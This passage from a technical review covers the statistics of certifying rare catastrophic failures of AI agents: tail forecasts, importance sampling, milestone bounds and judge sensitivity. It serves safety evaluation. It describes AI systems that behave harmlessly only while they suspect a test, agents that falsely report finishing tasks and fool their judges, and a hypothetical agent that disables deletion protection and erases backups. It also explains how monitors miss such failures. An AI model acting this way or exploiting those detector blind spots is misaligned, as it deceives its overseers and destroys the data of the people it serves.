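The evaluator can measure F(t) directly only up to the riskiest query in the evaluation set. Beyond that, the forecast relies on extreme-value theory. For a wide class of distributions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of a few known curves after rescaling, much as averages follow the bell curve. The evaluator fits such a curve to her riskiest queries and uses it to extrapolate to a larger number of queries.

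Suppose she measures the migration agent's risk on 1,000 tasks. One task in 10 has a risk above 0.0001%, one in 100 above 0.001%, and one in 1,000 above 0.01%. If the pattern continues, one task in 100,000 has a risk above 1%, and a deployment of 100,000 migrations has a 63% chance of including at least one such task.

The pattern may not continue. Suppose one customer in 50,000 uses a storage system on which the agent always deletes everything. The 1,000 test tasks have a 2% chance of including such a customer, and if they don't, the curve fits just as well as it would if no such customers existed. Extreme-value theory describes the limit as the number of draws grows, so it does not guarantee that 1,000 draws are enough to reveal the shape of the tail.

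Jones and colleagues discuss these assumptions. They hope past queries will often represent future ones. The possible improvements they mention are testing the fit of the curve, modelling whether the evaluation set captures the tail, and adding uncertainty estimates. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as queries arrive, which makes the forecast less vulnerable to changes in how people use the model.

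Their forecasts also need an elicitation probability for every evaluation query, which takes many samples to measure. Angell and colleagues report that the forecasts used the probability of one specific harmful text as a substitute. They replaced this with their own estimates and used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. A company that extrapolates from 1,000 tasks to a million depends far more on the shape of the curve.

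### Exact lower bounds

When plain sampling finds no harmful answers, its lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a positive lower bound by searching the tree of possible answers. Each branch adds a token whose probability the model provides, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that piece of text.

The search repeatedly extends whichever unfinished text looks both likely and close to harmful. When the safety check classifies a text as harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. Because the branches are mutually exclusive, the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm. If the search finds one harmful branch with a probability of 0.2% and another with 0.05%, the true probability of harm is at least 0.25%, whatever the unexplored branches contain. This bound holds with certainty,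 so it has no error level δ, but a poor search makes it lower than it could be.

The method assumes that a harmful text remains harmful however it continues. For the migration agent, "lost beyond recovery" meets this condition, but "deleted the live database" does not if the agent can restore the database a minute later and the company does not count that as harm. A more serious obstacle is that an agent's runs also depend on how the servers respond. The model does not provide probabilities for these responses, so the evaluator needs a simulator in which those probabilities are known.

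In the experiments, the lower bounds reached about 6 in 10 million for the small Llama model and the prompt that openly mentioned a bomb, and at most 3 in 100 trillion for Phi-4. Both were far below the upper bounds from sampling. But the search found an unusual token that reliably led Phi-4 to a harmful answer and that plain sampling would almost never have produced. Developers could use such findings to retrain the model.

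The same tree also gives an upper bound if unexplored branches count as harmful instead of harmless. But the search must then follow harmless answers to their end, and any single long answer has a tiny probability, so the unexplored share of the total probability stays close to 100% unless the answers are very short.

### From an estimate to a gate

A lower bound on the failure probability can justify blocking a release if it exceeds ε, but approving a release requires an upper bound, which an unbiased estimate does not provide.

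Suppose the migration agent destroys the data in every migration on shared storage (1% of migrations) and in every migration for a customer with an old database version (another 5%). Its failure probability is 6%. The tester suspects only shared storage, so she draws half of her 1,000 tests from it and, on average, only one test in 10,000 from customers with the old version.

In 90% of such evaluations, no test involves the old version. The estimate is then about 1%, and because the weighted results vary little, the usual bell-curve formula gives an upper bound of 1.05%. The effective sample size, which the previous section used to judge a log, is 51% of the runs, high enough to raise no concern. In the other 10% of evaluations, a task with the old version usually appears once, with a weight of 500, and the estimate rises to 51%. The average over all evaluations is 6%, which is correct, but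 a company that relies on the bell-curve bound would deploy the agent nine times out of ten.

Common measures of accuracy, such as squared error, can hide this problem. If the true probability is p, an estimate near zero has a squared error of about p², while an estimate of 100p has a squared error of nearly 10,000p². Yang and colleagues' estimates for one event with a probability of about one in ten billion were consistently too low, yet this event showed their largest improvement over plain sampling when measured by squared error. They therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude. They also warn that the weights seen in testing cannot show that the proposal distribution covers failures it has never produced.

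An upper bound is valid only if the evaluator knows a limit on the weights before testing. In the example, the limit is 500. When none of the 1,000 tests is an old-version task, the empirical Bernstein bound is above 400%, and the gate correctly rejects the agent.

The tester can lower the limit on the weights to 2 by drawing half of her tasks from the ordinary deployment mix and calculating the weights for the combined distribution. About 25 of the 1,000 tasks would then involve the old version, and the upper bound would be about 10%, so the gate would still block deployment, this time because the sample contains failures. Angell and colleagues also mix the original model into their proposal, but at every word. This guarantees that the proposal can produce every answer, but with an equal mix the largest possible weight doubles with each word. Using the original model to generate half of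 the complete answers would keep the limit at 2.

If no weight on a possible failure exceeds b, then p is at most b times the failure probability under the proposal. The evaluator can calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound from her test runs and multiply it by b. When no run fails, the result is tighter than the bound from plain testing only if b is less than 1. But the weights average exactly 1 under the proposal, so they cannot all be below 1. Testing some tasks more often than they occur in deployment means testing others less often, and the failures may be among those. A different formula cannot avoid this problem, because under any proposal some group of tasks with a deployment share of ε receives at most a share ε of the tests. If all the failures are in that group, the chance of seeing no failures is at least as high as in plain testing.

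Evidence from outside the test can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the company gives the agent read-only access to the backups of 90% of its customers, so that it cannot destroy their data. The tester can then test only on the other 10%, where every weight is 0.1. If 299 runs there are clean, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% in that group and 0.1% overall. Plain testing would need 2,995 clean runs for the same overall bound. The overall bound holds only if the access controls work.

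Splitting can also give a valid upper bound if the evaluator fixes the levels beforehand and has independent runs at each one. She can compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound for each factor, allowing each a third of the permitted error, and multiply the three bounds. With 100, 100 and 50 events in 1,000 runs each, the 95% bound on losing every copy is 0.1%, twice the estimate. RareTrap does not meet these conditions because it chooses the levels from the data and generates new prompts by altering old ones.

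Importance sampling can justify blocking a release more easily than approving one. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative unbiased estimate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true value, so one twentieth of the estimate is a 95% lower bound on the failure probability p. This holds even if the proposal distribution misses most of the failures. If the highest acceptable failure probability is 0.1%, an estimate above 2% is enough to reject the policy.

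### Estimating risk without finding a failure

All of these methods depend on failures or near-failures that testers can produce. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating the probability of catastrophe from the network's structure, without finding an input that causes it.

Its main example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm. A red team trying to provoke such suggestions may search for a long time and find nothing. The Center is particularly concerned about a system that intends to cause harm later but pretends to be harmless while it suspects a test. Such a system might reveal itself by mistake only once in a trillion tests, too rarely for a red team to notice. A harmless system would suggest a harmful action far less often still, because complicated catastrophes rarely happen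 by accident. Even a rough estimate of these tiny probabilities could therefore distinguish the two.

Suppose a network triggers the catastrophe detector only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Testers could not observe such an event, but they could measure how often each feature is active using a few thousand inputs.

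The Center proposes to extend this reasoning to a whole network, including a detector that is itself a neural network. One version describes the inputs by a multidimensional bell curve, then calculates the bell curve that best approximates the activity in each successive layer, up to the detector's output. Another version describes each layer as a sum of independent features. Both risk losing the information that matters most, because a good description of typical activity can omit a feature that is active only before a catastrophe. The Center considers it a major open question how to better measure accuracy for such rare cases.

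The example with 20 features also shows why a deployment decision could not rely on the resulting estimate. If the features always occur together, the probability is 1% instead of the 10⁻⁴⁰ calculated by assuming independence, although each feature's own probability is the same in both cases. An evaluator would need a proven limit on how far the features can depart from independence, which the proposed methods do not provide.

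When the Center published the proposal, the proposed methods had not beaten importance sampling in the Center's own experiments. Two of the collaborators, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, later published work on rare outputs of language models. Yang and colleagues describe that work as using importance sampling to find inputs for which a chosen word becomes the model's most likely next word. Predicting a single word is a much simpler problem than predicting whether an agent will destroy a customer's data over hundreds of commands.

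## Bounding a long task from tests of its steps

Some catastrophes require several things to go wrong in order. On a well-protected system, the migration agent can destroy a customer's data only if it obtains an administrator's password, switches off deletion protection, erases the backups and then deletes the live database. If the agent has a 5% chance of getting through each stage, it gets through all four in one run out of 160,000. Ruling out a risk that small takes about 480,000 runs of the whole task without a catastrophe, whereas a few dozen tests of each stage show roughly how often the agent gets through it.

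In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea to study whether language models could complete dangerous tasks. Their method divides a task into ordered milestones. The evaluator puts the agent in a prepared state at the start of each milestone and measures how often it passes. She then multiplies these success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task, as when splitting a rare event into nested ones. Success here means that the agent completed part of a dangerous task, so lower success rates are better for safety.

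An evaluator who multiplies upper bounds instead of estimates again has to divide the permitted error among them. With ten failed attempts at each of four milestones and a total permitted error of 2.5%, each bound is 40% and their product is 2.5%, which is a weak result for forty tests. The product also covers only a single pass through the task, but an agent that meets an obstacle usually tries again.

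### What a failed attempt erases

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent completes a chain of k milestones within B attempts. Each attempt is one try at one milestone. A success takes the agent to the next milestone, and a failure sends it back to the last checkpoint.

At one extreme, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. The company's servers might respond to each blocked command by changing the password and restoring all the settings. If $p_i$ is the chance of passing milestone i, then

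$$\Pr[\text{completion within } B] \le (B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

At the other extreme, the agent keeps all its progress. Once it has the password, it can try to switch off deletion protection as often as it likes. The bound becomes

$$\Pr[\text{completion within } B] \le \binom{B}{k}\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

Both bounds come from counting the ways to finish. Suppose there are four milestones and six attempts. An agent that loses all its progress at each failure needs four successes in a row, which can happen in three ways: on attempts 1 to 4, 2 to 5 or 3 to 6. An agent that keeps its progress can succeed on any four of the six attempts, which gives 15 ways. Each way has a probability of at most $p_1p_2p_3p_4$, and the probability that at least one of them happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

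The difference grows quickly with the number of attempts. If the agent has a 10% chance of passing each milestone and makes 100 attempts, full reset gives 97 possibilities and a bound of 0.97%. Full retention gives about 3.9 million possibilities, so the bound is useless, and the agent finishes about 99% of the time. A single checkpoint halfway gives 4,753 possibilities and a bound of 48%.

Checkpoints also affect where the evaluator should test. If the first three milestones form one segment and the fourth forms its own, an agent with enough attempts will almost certainly pass the fourth once it gets there, so testing that milestone adds almost no information. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the overall risk is small, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in segments that the agent is still unlikely to complete within its allotted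 attempts.

### Four milestones with ten failures each

The worked example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses Phuong and colleagues' published results for two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On a task called "Implement paper", each model failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had bounded the chance of success in one complete trial, whereas Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

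They avoid the weak product of separate bounds by judging all forty tests together. A model with given values of $p_1$ to $p_4$ fails all of them with probability

$$\left[(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)\right]^{10}.$$

The evaluator rules out every combination of success rates that would make the probability of forty failures in a row less than 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the product $p_1p_2p_3p_4$ is largest when all four rates are 8.8%, which gives a bound of about 0.006%. This is about 400 times lower than the 2.5% from bounding each stage separately, because forty failures in a row would be very unlikely if several stages had high success rates. The evaluator must fix the number of tests beforehand, and the rule gives no bound if any attempt succeeds.

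With full reset, the first bound guarantees a risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. The true limit is slightly higher because the counting argument includes starting points in the middle of an unsuccessful series, where the agent is not at the first milestone. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185. That is the exact limit under this rule, because at 186 attempts the risk exceeds 1% in a model with four success rates of 8.8%. With full retention, the limit is 10 attempts.

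The table shows how the limits change with the number of failed tests at each milestone. It uses the simple bound for full reset and an exact calculation for full retention.

| Failed tests per milestone | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the tests roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone. With full reset, the four halvings multiply, so the evaluator can cover about fifteen times as many attempts, compared with only about twice as many with full retention. Certifying a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed tests with full reset and 16 million with full retention.

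For the migration gate, with ε and δ both at 5%, ten failed tests at each of the four stages would cover 1,847 attempts if a failed attempt erases all of the agent's progress, and 19 if it erases none. An agent that issues hundreds of commands per migration could make 19 attempts while migrating one customer. Instead of running more tests, the company may find it easier to change the servers, for example by cancelling the agent's permissions after every blocked command. If the company doesn't know what a failed attempt erases, it should assume that the agent keeps its progress.

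### When one cause decides every attempt

These limits depend on three conditions. First, the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal, and progress within a segment must not survive a failure. Second, every attempt must count towards the budget. Third, the next attempt's chance of success must not exceed the success rate in the tests from prepared states, whatever has happened so far. The agent may remember earlier attempts and change its approach, as long as this never raises its chance above that rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between test and deployment the transport assumption, and they stress that the tests do not check it.

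Their counterexample has two milestones and one hidden variable. For the migration agent, the variable could be a forgotten script on 5% of customers' servers that gives the agent full rights and suppresses every warning. The agent always passes both milestones at the first attempt on those servers and never passes either elsewhere. An evaluator who tests each milestone on randomly chosen customers measures a 5% success rate at both. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.25% chance of completing the task in two attempts, but the true chance is 5%, because passing the first milestone means the script is present and the second attempt is certain to succeed. The average success rates are correct, but they violate the third condition, which requires the limit to hold after every possible history.

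The same problem would invalidate the four-milestone certificate. If such a script were present on slightly more than 1% of servers, the true risk would exceed the 1% limit, yet all forty tests would fail 67% of the time. The evaluator would therefore issue a false certificate 67% of the time instead of at most 2.5%.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) studied systems that fail only if all their components fail. They showed that if the components may depend on each other in any way, separate tests of the components give no tighter a bound than the same number of tests of the whole system. If the stages of the task may also depend on each other in any way, forty failed stage tests would give an upper bound of about 9%. The figure of 0.006% for one pass through the task therefore depends on the third condition as much as on the tests.

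Coding agents show strong dependence between steps. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps. If it passed each step independently at that rate, it would solve about 6% of five-step tasks and fewer of the longer ones, but it solved 18.5% of all tasks.

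Some of this dependence arises because tasks and models differ, so the same task is easy or hard at every step. Some probably arises because a failed step leaves broken code for the next one. Starting each step from a correct reference solution would separate these causes, but Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. Their steps are also ordinary engineering requests, so the figures do not show how strongly the stages of a catastrophe depend on each other, though they give little reason to assume that the stages are independent.

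Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared the milestone method with whole runs, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times. When they counted only the whole runs that passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When they counted every run with a correct final answer, it fell outside for seven of ten tasks, and the method's estimates were consistently too low because the agents had found other routes to the answer. Similarly, a migration agent can use one command to delete the whole storage volume, losing both the backups and the live database. Underestimating a dangerous ability could lead a company to release an agent that it should hold back.

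For the later milestones, Højmark and colleagues started the agent from states it had reached in successful tests of the earlier ones. This helps preserve hidden causes, because servers with the forgotten script would be over-represented among the runs that passed the first milestone. But if the agent has never passed the first milestone, there are no such states, and the evaluator has to build starting states for the later milestones by hand. The bound depends most heavily on the transport assumption in this case.

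Stage tests can also overestimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is safer than underestimating it. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a "composition gap" in mathematics, where a language model solves every tested intermediate step of a problem but not the problem itself. A model with a similar gap would be less likely to complete a catastrophic sequence than tests of the separate stages would indicate.

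### Layers that must all hold

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, combine probabilities for a different kind of system, an agent with three layers of safety checks. They argue that an agent needs all three layers, each of which relies on the guarantee of the one before. In their example, a robot visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against instructions and rules, the second checks whether it may operate in its surroundings, and the third prevents collisions while it moves. A run is safe only if all three layers hold.

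They assign the layers illustrative success probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%, loosely based on published results for similar components. The failure probabilities add up to 23%, so a run is safe at least 77% of the time, however the failures are related. If the layers fail independently, the figure is 78.7%. If the first layer also removes plans that would have caused trouble later, their chain-rule calculation gives 85.7%.

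Another formula from Bensalem and colleagues is not a valid lower bound, because it adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together and so counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. In their example it gives 83.0%, but the exact calculation from the same failure rates gives 82.6%. The chain rule is also exact, yet it gives 85.7%, so the illustrative inputs contradict each other. Bensalem and colleagues do not present any of these figures as a certificate. They regard estimating the probabilities as an open problem, partly because the steps of a run depend on each other and several layers may use the same language model.

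Overlapping failures lower the total risk in a system where every layer must hold, and raise it in the other kind. In the first kind, the illustrative values give a total risk between 10% and 23%, depending on the overlap. Adding the layers' failure probabilities therefore never understates the risk, but testing the layers separately saves no work. To pass a 5% gate at 95% confidence, a company would need 60 clean tests of each layer, or 180 in total, even if it judged all the results together. Testing the whole system would take 59 clean runs.

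Testing the layers separately could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if harm requires all three to fail. With the same values, the risk would be 0.04% if the layers failed independently. If the layers share a language model with one blind spot, the risk could be as high as 5%.

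## Errors that enter during testing

A company can run 59 test migrations, record no catastrophe, apply the correct formula and still report an upper bound that is too low. The detector may have missed a loss, or the runs may have repeated the same few situations. The company may also have kept testing until the record looked good, or tested many versions of the agent and reported only the best. Developers can make any of these errors deliberately or by honest mistake, and readers can't tell from the 59 recorded results alone whether they did.

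### Missed failures

A detector's sensitivity s is the share of catastrophes that it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Together with p they determine the observed failure rate:

$$r = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)p.$$

Suppose the migration company's detector flags 80% of data losses and never raises a false alarm, so that r is 0.8p. After 59 clean runs, r is at most 4.95%. This means p is at most 4.95% divided by 0.8, or 6.2%, so the agent does not pass the 5% gate. To pass, the company has to show that r is at most 4%, which takes 74 clean runs.

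False alarms have the opposite effect. If f is 3%, an agent that never loses data has a 17% chance of completing 59 runs without an alarm. An engineer can check each alarm by hand because there are few of them, but a missed failure could be in any of the runs without an alarm. Some detectors' errors are mostly false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports 112 false alarms and 2 missed violations for one model judge (a language model that grades another model's work), so the judge's raw counts overstated the risk.

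Solving the equation for p gives a corrected estimate, (r − f)/(s − f), which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when s and f are close. With a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, an error of one percentage point in r shifts the estimate by ten points.

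If the detector flags nothing, the corrected estimate is zero or negative, however many failures there were. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic gate for a food-ordering agent that flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. An evaluator should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole detector, from the run to the recorded score.

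### Measuring the detector

Suppose the company deliberately destroys data in 50 practice migrations and the detector flags 40 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound at 97.5% confidence is only 66%. The company can assign half of its 5% error level to this bound and the other half to the test runs. The two error probabilities add up to at most 5%, so the combined bound on p holds with at least 95% confidence. The company then needs 110 clean runs to pass the gate, instead of the 74 it would need if the sensitivity were known to be 80%.

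If the detector catches all 50 losses, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 93%, and the company needs 78 clean runs. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also allows for undetected errors when a scorer has missed nothing in calibration. With 48 calibration examples for each of two conditions, the corrected difference between the conditions could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

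Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test for this kind of gate. The test converts the threshold ε into a threshold for the observed rate, f + (s − f)ε, then lowers it to allow for chance in the test runs and for uncertainty about s and f, which are estimated from a small set labelled by people. Its error level is only approximate because it relies on the bell curve. If the detector catches every labelled failure, the term for uncertainty about s is zero, which is the same flaw that makes the bell-curve shortcut useless when no failures are observed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds there. They also require separate data for choosing the detector, because the one that scores best on the calibration set may have done so partly by luck.

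A random sample of 100 runs from an agent near the 5% threshold contains only about five catastrophes, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well. Planting failures provides enough of them, but the planted ones may be easier to spot. Lee and colleagues state the necessary assumption that the judge treats failures in the calibration set and the test set alike. For the migration agent, this means planting subtle corruption as well as empty databases.

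### How well model judges detect failures

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs of agents working with electronic health records and inserted one error into each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight judges, given the full record of each run, each caught 71% to 96% of 416 such errors and raised false alarms on 1% to 14% of the correct runs. If the migration company's detector had a known sensitivity in that range, and engineers cleared its false alarms, the gate would require 61 to 83 clean runs.

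An average sensitivity can mislead, because the judges caught 99% of wrong units but only 49% of values the agent had misreported. If all the migration agent's failures were as hard to spot as the misreported values, it would need 121 clean runs. Combining the six judges helped little because they tended to miss the same errors. Adding a rule-based checker to a majority vote of the judges raised detection from 87% to 97%.

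The results also depend on what information the judge is given. When Ghafouri's judges received only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) explains why such a judge can still appear to work. His judge received a customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often because the text it received was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Evaluators can identify a useless detector by comparing how often it flags faulty runs with how often it flags the correct runs they came from.

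Agents' reports can mislead judges too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have finished a task when the database showed they hadn't. Given one such run and one real success, the best of five judge models would rate the false one as more suspicious only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages.

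A judge that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had pairs of agents work in sequence on 18,000 tasks. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where either did. Judges' false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 90% across the 20 models that *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested on conversations with AI companions. For database migrations, a program that restores the backup and compares it with the original row by row is likely to detect failures better than any model that reads the agent's account.

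### Runs that repeat each other

Suppose the company builds 10 migration scenarios and runs the agent six times on each. All 60 runs are clean, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure probability. But if the scenario alone decides the outcome, the company has only 10 independent results, each repeated six times. An agent that always destroys the data in 20% of scenarios would then have an 11% chance of passing all 60 runs.

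The exact correction counts scenarios instead of runs. A scenario scores 1 if any of its six runs ends in catastrophe, and 0 otherwise. If the scenarios are random draws from the deployment mix, the 10 scores are independent, and when all of them are 0 the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. This bounds the probability that a new scenario produces at least one catastrophe in six runs. It also bounds p, because a single run can't be more likely to end in catastrophe than at least one run in six.

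The common approximate correction replaces the n runs with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.1, the 60 runs are worth 40 and the bound is 7.2%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 17 and the bound is 16%. With ρ = 1 the formula gives 10 runs and the same 26% as the exact method. The agent passes the gate only if ρ is below about 0.005.

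The company cannot estimate the correlation ρ from sixty tests with no failures, because the results do not vary. It could use the value from an earlier agent, but the new agent may fail for different reasons. A very low ρ is also hard to justify for language models, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

When tests produce some failures, an evaluator can resample whole groups of related results to see how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for comparisons between reviews of scientific papers. It resamples entire papers and also varies the judge's sensitivity, which people had measured as 61 out of 70. If tests produce no failures, however, every resample also contains none and the estimate does not vary, so the company still has to count scenarios.

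The simplest remedy is to run 59 scenarios once each, but the scenarios must really differ. If engineers create every test server from one disk image with intact backups, the tests will never reveal a fault that appears only when backups are damaged, no matter how many customers' data the engineers load.

### Testing until the record looks good

A team that wants 59 clean migrations in a row can keep running the agent until it gets them. An agent with a failure probability of p = 5% is certain to produce such a streak eventually, after about 392 runs on average. The team's report of the last 59 runs would be accurate, but the 95% confidence level would be meaningless.

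A milder version of this error is to extend the test after a failure, which can look like good practice. Suppose a company plans 59 runs with no failures allowed. If there is a failure, it extends the test to 93 runs with at most one, then to 124 with at most two, and finally to 153 with at most three. Each of these tests has an error level of 5% if it is the only one the company plans to use. But an agent with a failure probability of p = 5% passes at least one of the four 10.6% of the time.

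To allow stopping at any time, the company can use Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, with ε as the candidate value of p. If the evaluator starts with one unit and always stakes a share s of her money on a harmless run, where s is no longer the sensitivity, then after n runs with k catastrophes she has

$$K_n = \left(1+\frac{s\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{n-k}(1-s)^k.$$

The gate approves the agent as soon as she has 20 units. If p is really 5% or more, her money stays level or shrinks on average, even if she stops betting once she reaches 20 units. By Markov's inequality, she therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. This result is Ville's inequality, and it holds no matter when she stops. Statisticians call her capital in the fair game, where p equals ε, a test martingale.

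With a stake of three quarters, the agent passes after 78 clean runs, or after 115 runs if one of them ends in catastrophe. Each further failure adds about 36 clean runs to the requirement. An agent that loses data in 1% of migrations eventually passes, after about 123 runs on average, whereas the fixed test of 153 runs rejects it 7% of the time. The drawback is the 19 additional runs required of an agent that never fails. Looser methods require more additional runs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a rule for identifying an agent's most common answer. The rule requires at least 53 identical answers before testing can stop, while a shortcut without the guarantee can stop after 9.

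Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same kind of bet to certify groups of agents, and in their tests no betting fraction gave an error rate above 4.71%. They point out that the runs need not be independent, as long as a bad agent's next run has at least an ε chance of failing whatever has happened so far. Repeats of one scenario violate this condition, since a clean first run makes a clean second run more likely. If the evaluator drew one scenario and ran it 78 times, an agent that always fails in 5% of scenarios would pass 95% of the time.

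### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses such bets to decide which of a model's answers an organization may release. The main example is a hospital that retrains its clinical assistant every week. Under its contract, at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The limit applies at all times, so the hospital can't offset a bad month with a good one.

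The method works in four steps:

1. The assistant answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence.
2. For each of 15 possible confidence cut-offs, the controller keeps a separate bet that the answers meeting that cut-off fail less than 5% of the time.
3. A cut-off becomes available when its bet has won enough money. The required amount is higher than 1/δ because there are 15 bets, any of which could succeed by luck.
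4. The hospital releases answers that meet the least strict available cut-off. If none is available, it releases nothing.

Retraining alone does not make the bets unfair, because each stake depends only on earlier results. The full guarantee also requires that higher confidence goes with fewer failures and that the safe cut-offs do not shift too quickly. Even then, it allows the failure rate to exceed 5% by a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers.

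In replays of eight sets of questions, the method's observed rate never exceeded the limit in 480 streams of answers. These streams came from replaying 48 combinations of question set and limit ten times each, so they provide much less evidence than 480 independent trials would. One rival method also had no violations but released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations, and another broke the limit in 142 streams. In live tests with retraining, the method stayed within limits of 15% to 40% and released at least half of the answers. It also stayed within its limit in 16 deliberately difficult orderings of the questions, but it released nothing in nine of them, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that the method never resorted to refusing everything.

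Khosravi and Huo assume a verifier that applies fixed rules and leave model judges with known error rates to future work. Failures that the verifier misses would therefore weaken this guarantee, as they weaken the 59-run test. The method is useful when the verifier's result arrives too late to stop an answer. If a hospital had the result in time, it could withhold every answer that failed.

### Choosing among versions

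Suppose the company has 20 versions of the migration agent, all with p = 5%, and gives each its own 59 test runs. Each version has a 4.8% chance of finishing its runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one version does so is about 63%. A report on a version that passes looks the same as if the company had tested only that version.

One correction divides the error level by the number of versions. For 20 versions, this lowers the level from 5% to 0.25%, so each version needs 117 clean runs, or 147 if the detector catches only 80% of failures. The chance of approving any bad version is then at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. This limit holds even if the versions' results are related, so all 20 can be tested on the same 117 tasks, provided that the company finalizes the versions beforehand.

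Alternatively, the company can choose a version by any method and then give it a fresh test of 59 runs. Luck in those runs cannot have affected the choice, because they take place after it. This usually costs less, but the company gets only one attempt. If the chosen version fails and the second-best takes its own fresh test, the company is again testing several versions at 5% each. The noisy selection method of Cho and colleagues avoids setting data aside, but it works only for single decisions.

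A company that doesn't know how many versions it will try can give the kth version an error level of δ/(k(k + 1)). These levels never add up to more than δ, however many versions it tries. The first version then needs 72 clean runs, the second 94 and the tenth 151.

### Fixing failures and reusing the tests

When a test reveals a failure, engineers naturally repair the agent and run the same test again. Suppose the agent has 60 separate faults, each of which always destroys the data in a different 0.1% of migrations, so that p is 6%. A test of 59 migrations reveals three or four of the faults, and fixing those lowers p to about 5.6%. The same 59 migrations are now certain to produce no failures, so the formula gives an upper bound of 4.95%, which is below p. On 59 fresh migrations, the repaired agent would have about a 3% chance of no failures.

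The second test is not valid evidence because the engineers built the new version to pass those tasks, so the tasks are no longer random draws for it. Dividing the error level by the number of versions does not help, because each version here depends on earlier results. As *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains, that correction applies to versions chosen without knowledge of the test. The straightforward solution is to use a new test set for every version. The old tasks can still be used to check that a repair works and that later changes do not undo it.

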